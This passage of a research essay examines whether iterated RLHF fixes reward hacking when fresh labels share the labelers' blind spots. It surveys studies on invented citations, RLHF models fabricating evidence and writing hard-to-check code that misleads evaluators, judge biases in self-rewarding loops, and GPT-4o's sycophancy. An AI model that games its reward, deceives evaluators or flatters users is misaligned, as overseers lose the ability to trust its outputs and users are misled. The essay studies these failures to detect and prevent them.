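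*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a search model against a detector that keeps learning to recognize its exploits. This competition doesn't by itself provide an independent standard for judging responses. The detector works from the reward model's internal representations, so it may struggle if those representations don't distinguish a good response from a convincing imitation.

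The search avoids this dependence when answers can be checked. *Reward Under Attack* studies reward models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. A policy trained on their grades achieved nearly perfect scores while getting less than 4 percent of the problems right, which was clear from comparing its answers with the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't need a second reward model either, because gibberish is obviously a bad answer. Neither approach works for a fluent, plausible response to an open-ended question, where the search still depends on the judgment of people or of models trained on their preferences.

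## When the fresh labels contain the same error

Searching for exploits helps only if someone recognizes them as exploits. If the labelers approve of an exploit, retraining can make the reward model predict their labels more accurately while the policy gets worse.

### How accuracy can rise while quality falls

Suppose labelers comparing a good answer with one that has invented citations check the sources only a fifth of the time. They choose the good answer when they check and the other when they don't. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when answers with invented citations score $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ points more than good ones. More labels from the same people would make the estimate of this gap more precise, but would not shrink it. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the best policy makes answers with invented citations about a million times as likely, relative to good answers, as they were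 at the start.

The same labelers may be reliable on other pairs. Suppose they pick the better response in 90 percent of those, and the old reward model ranks all the other pairs correctly but does no better than chance on the citation pairs. Once the policy often invents citations, citation pairs might make up half of a new batch.

| Reward model's accuracy on the new batch | Before retraining | After retraining |
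|---|---|---|
| Against the labels | 70% | 85% |
| Against the gold reward | 75% | 50% |

A team that tests its reward model on held-out labels would see a 15-point gain. Meta measured gains of about this size for its character models. These gains would look the same whether retraining had corrected the reward model or taught it the annotators' mistakes.

On any pair, the reward model disagrees with the gold reward if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, but not if both are true. Let $e_{\text{fit}}$ be the share of pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label, $e_{\text{label}}$ the share where the label is wrong, and $e_{\text{gold}}$ the share where the reward model is wrong. Then

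$$|e_{\text{label}} - e_{\text{fit}}| \;\le\; e_{\text{gold}} \;\le\; e_{\text{label}} + e_{\text{fit}}.$$

Retraining lowers $e_{\text{fit}}$. As $e_{\text{fit}}$ approaches zero, the reward model's error rate approaches the labelers' error rate on whatever the policy now produces.

Invented citations are a realistic example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check a response's citations to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, and that preference pipelines skip this step because it is expensive.

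### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to spot errors. They used two tasks where they could establish the right answer. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests.

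The team trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from people who judged arguments about such passages without a time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

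The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but approval rose in all of them.

| Setup | Rise in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
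|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the first setup, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

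The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. But the reading model had become better at fabricating plausible evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests, while the program from before RLHF passed 58.3 percent.

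As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness then improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. Since the control also used reinforcement learning, this suggests that the flaws in the reward caused most of the effect.

### What this implies for a second round

The experiment trained each policy once against a fixed reward and never fed the evaluators' judgments back into training, so it was not iterated RLHF. We can still estimate what those judgments would have contributed to a second round. The following figures show how many of every 100 wrong outputs the evaluators would have rejected.

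| Setup | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 59 | 35 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 53 | 30 |
| Programming | 70 | 52 |

Retraining on these judgments would probably reinforce the errors in the reading task, where evaluators would label most wrong answers correct. It might still help in programming, where they would label slightly more than half of the wrong programs incorrect. But evaluators may nearly always approve certain kinds of bug, and the policy would shift toward programs with those bugs.

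Who provides the new labels could matter a great deal. The task-specific reward model had learned from readers with no time limit, so some of its errors may have been off-distribution ones that the same readers would have corrected. Readers with only three minutes would probably have confirmed them. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' time or ability, so their study does not show how much extra time would have helped.

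### Preferences that come without reasons

Labels can reinforce an exploit even if the labeler doesn't like it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) engineered a policy whose better responses tended to contain the word "AI". When two responses differed in little else, their labeler, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79.4 percent of the time. But in the policy's own samples, the word came with higher quality, and a preference label doesn't record the reason for the choice, so the reward model learned to reward both quality and the word.

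The team then ran five rounds with fresh labels. The word still spread quickly in the early rounds. Retraining suppressed it only later, and quality improved more slowly as a result. By then the policy was using the word in nearly every response, so most new pairs contained it in both responses. Such pairs dilute the earlier evidence in the word's favor but provide no evidence against it.

In this case, the labeler could have corrected the error if it had seen pairs of equally good responses that differed in their use of the word, but drawing more samples from the same policy rarely produced such pairs. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a strong link between quality and an unwanted habit arises in ordinary training.

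### A model that labels its own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an iterated loop in which the policy was also the labeler. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and examples of grading to get a first model, M1. M1 wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded them out of five. The team paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trained M1 on these pairs with DPO to get M2. They then repeated the process with M2 to get M3.

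| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length, characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
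| MMLU, exam questions | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

The win rate doubled, while scores on tests with fixed answers stayed level or fell by a few points. Yuan and colleagues expected little improvement on those tests because the training prompts had little to do with them, so the drop alone doesn't show that the judge was wrong. The model's rankings came to match human rankings more closely, but the ranked responses came from an existing dataset. The model could have become better at judging those responses while overrating the long ones it had begun to write.

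Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the win rate and that they had not established whether reward hacking occurred. GPT-4, the judge, was separate from the labeler but may have shared its preference for longer responses. The researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions blind and preferred later models by growing margins, but people have this preference too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that annotators in several preference-collection pipelines tended to pick the longer response.

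Later that year, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributed the growth in length to the judge's bias and reran the method with a correction. The team chose the shortest of the responses scoring near the top as the winner, and the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the loser. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, average length hardly changed, from 1,983 to 2,005 characters. The win rate, adjusted for length, still rose from 26.9 to 35.5 percent. A model can therefore improve by training on its own labels, at least according to GPT-4, and much of the improvement doesn't come from longer responses.

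The team also tried to improve the judge by having the model compare pairs of its own judgments and training it on its choices. This brought the judge's ratings closer to GPT-4's, and the final length-adjusted win rate reached 39.4 percent. But it made other biases worse. After one round, the model chose whichever judgment gave the higher score 97.7 percent of the time, up from 63.0 percent. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds, leaving little room to separate good responses from excellent ones. Between judgments with equal scores, the model chose the one presented first 87.8 percent of the time, up from 47.8 percent.

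When the model in training is also the labeler, each round can enlarge its mistakes, whereas a human labeler's blind spot may stay the same from round to round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a simple version of this loop, which it describes as entirely self-contained. The reward is the log-probability that the model itself gives a response. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 60 percent and the right one 30 percent, the wrong answer gets the higher reward, and no signal from outside the loop corrects the error.

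### User feedback in GPT-4o, 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

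OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the sycophancy. It believed that these changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the ratings or describes repeated retraining of a reward model.

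The tests before release are more informative about labeler error. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the signals from users were positive. Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so the same kind of approval contributed to both the reward and the evidence that the reward was working. OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy at the time.

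### Can better labelers correct the error?

The main reply is that a blind spot depends on who is labeling, so fresh labels can correct the error if labelers are given more time, training or tools. In 2020, better-trained labelers stopped rewarding copied summaries, which supports this view.

In the citation example, assistance changes what the policy learns only if it brings labelers past a threshold. If it doubles the share of comparisons in which they catch invented citations, from 20 percent to 40, the lead of answers with invented citations over good answers falls from 1.39 points to 0.41, but the policy still learns to invent citations. At 60 percent, good answers lead by 0.41 points, and the policy learns to give those instead.

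Some recent experiments show that better labels improve the trained model. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) compared two 8-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, one on a medical benchmark's original labels and the other on revised labels. On 50 cases that physicians had labeled, the model trained on the original labels averaged 38.4 percent late in training, while the model trained on the revised labels averaged 51.9 percent. The choice of labels mattered less on the remaining cases, where the two sets largely agreed.

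Better labels don't have to be expensive if people check the right pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) started with labels from GPT-4o and directed human annotators to 6 or 7 percent of the data. The resulting policies had higher win rates than policies trained on AI labels alone, on AI labels plus the same number of randomly placed human labels, or entirely on human labels. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a different model from the labeler, but the two models might share preferences that people don't have.

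AI assistance has a more mixed record. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw a model's critiques caught more bugs in code than people who didn't, but adds that people may be unable to tell whether a critique is accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for writing such critiques, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone. If people add nothing to the model's judgments, their labels may contain the same errors.

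Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, is another way to help labelers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses it to label rewards. The paper also cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but all four methods became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. Each round of iterated RLHF is supposed to produce a stronger policy, so labelers who can judge the policy in round 1 may no longer be able to by round 5.

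Another proposal changes how developers use the labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests estimating what the labeler believes happened and treating the feedback as a judgment of that. For the robot hand, approval would then count in favor of actually grasping the ball. This works only if developers can tell what the labeler believed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing labelers representative samples of the current policy's behavior between rounds, and warns that a selection that hides failures would mislead them.

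Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, are more pessimistic about RLHF. With unreliable supervision, supervised fine-tuning remained somewhat effective, but DPO did not improve the model further. They got better results by using the comparisons to decide which human demonstrations to replace with the model's own responses, then fine-tuning again on the revised data.

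None of these studies varies labeler quality from round to round while keeping the rest of an RLHF loop fixed. They show that label quality matters and that assistance can help, but not whether assistance can keep up with a policy being trained against it.

### An evaluator outside the loop

Only a judge independent of the labelers can expose a blind spot they share with the reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes policies that earn reward with repetitive nonsense, a failure that only a judge kept out of training reveals.

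The evaluator also needs information the labelers lack, such as the full set of tests for a program or the time to look up every citation. Without that information, a successful correction can look like a failure. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length but also lowered their accuracy on preference data. Accuracy against the annotators' labels should fall whether the annotators were wrong to favor long responses or the longer responses really were better.

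The audit can be small. Suppose an independent evaluator finds 200 wrong answers among the policy's responses in each round, and the team checks how many of them the labelers approved. A rise in the approval rate from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, as in the second of Wen and colleagues' setups, would be about five times its standard error.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tracks a similar measure during training. Every ten steps, the policy answers 100 problems twice, and the team counts the wrong responses that the judge accepts. The team subtracts the starting rate so that the judge's initial errors don't count as exploitation. But a low rate gives little information about flaws the policy hasn't yet found. In one run, the team deliberately gave the judge a flaw, but the policy produced only five relevant responses in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit it.

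Researchers could combine these ideas to test iterated RLHF directly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs a clean judge with one that has a known bias, such as giving higher scores to responses that praise themselves. The policy trains on the biased judge's scores while the clean judge measures the result. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, each a single training run, so a labeler's bias does not always lead to an exploit. In a version with several rounds, the biased judge would label every new batch in one group of runs, and a second group would switch to the clean judge's labels after the exploit appeared. If the clean judge's scores recovered only after the switch, the biased labels would have been preventing the recovery. A third judge would have to give the final grade, because the clean one would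 by then be supplying labels too.
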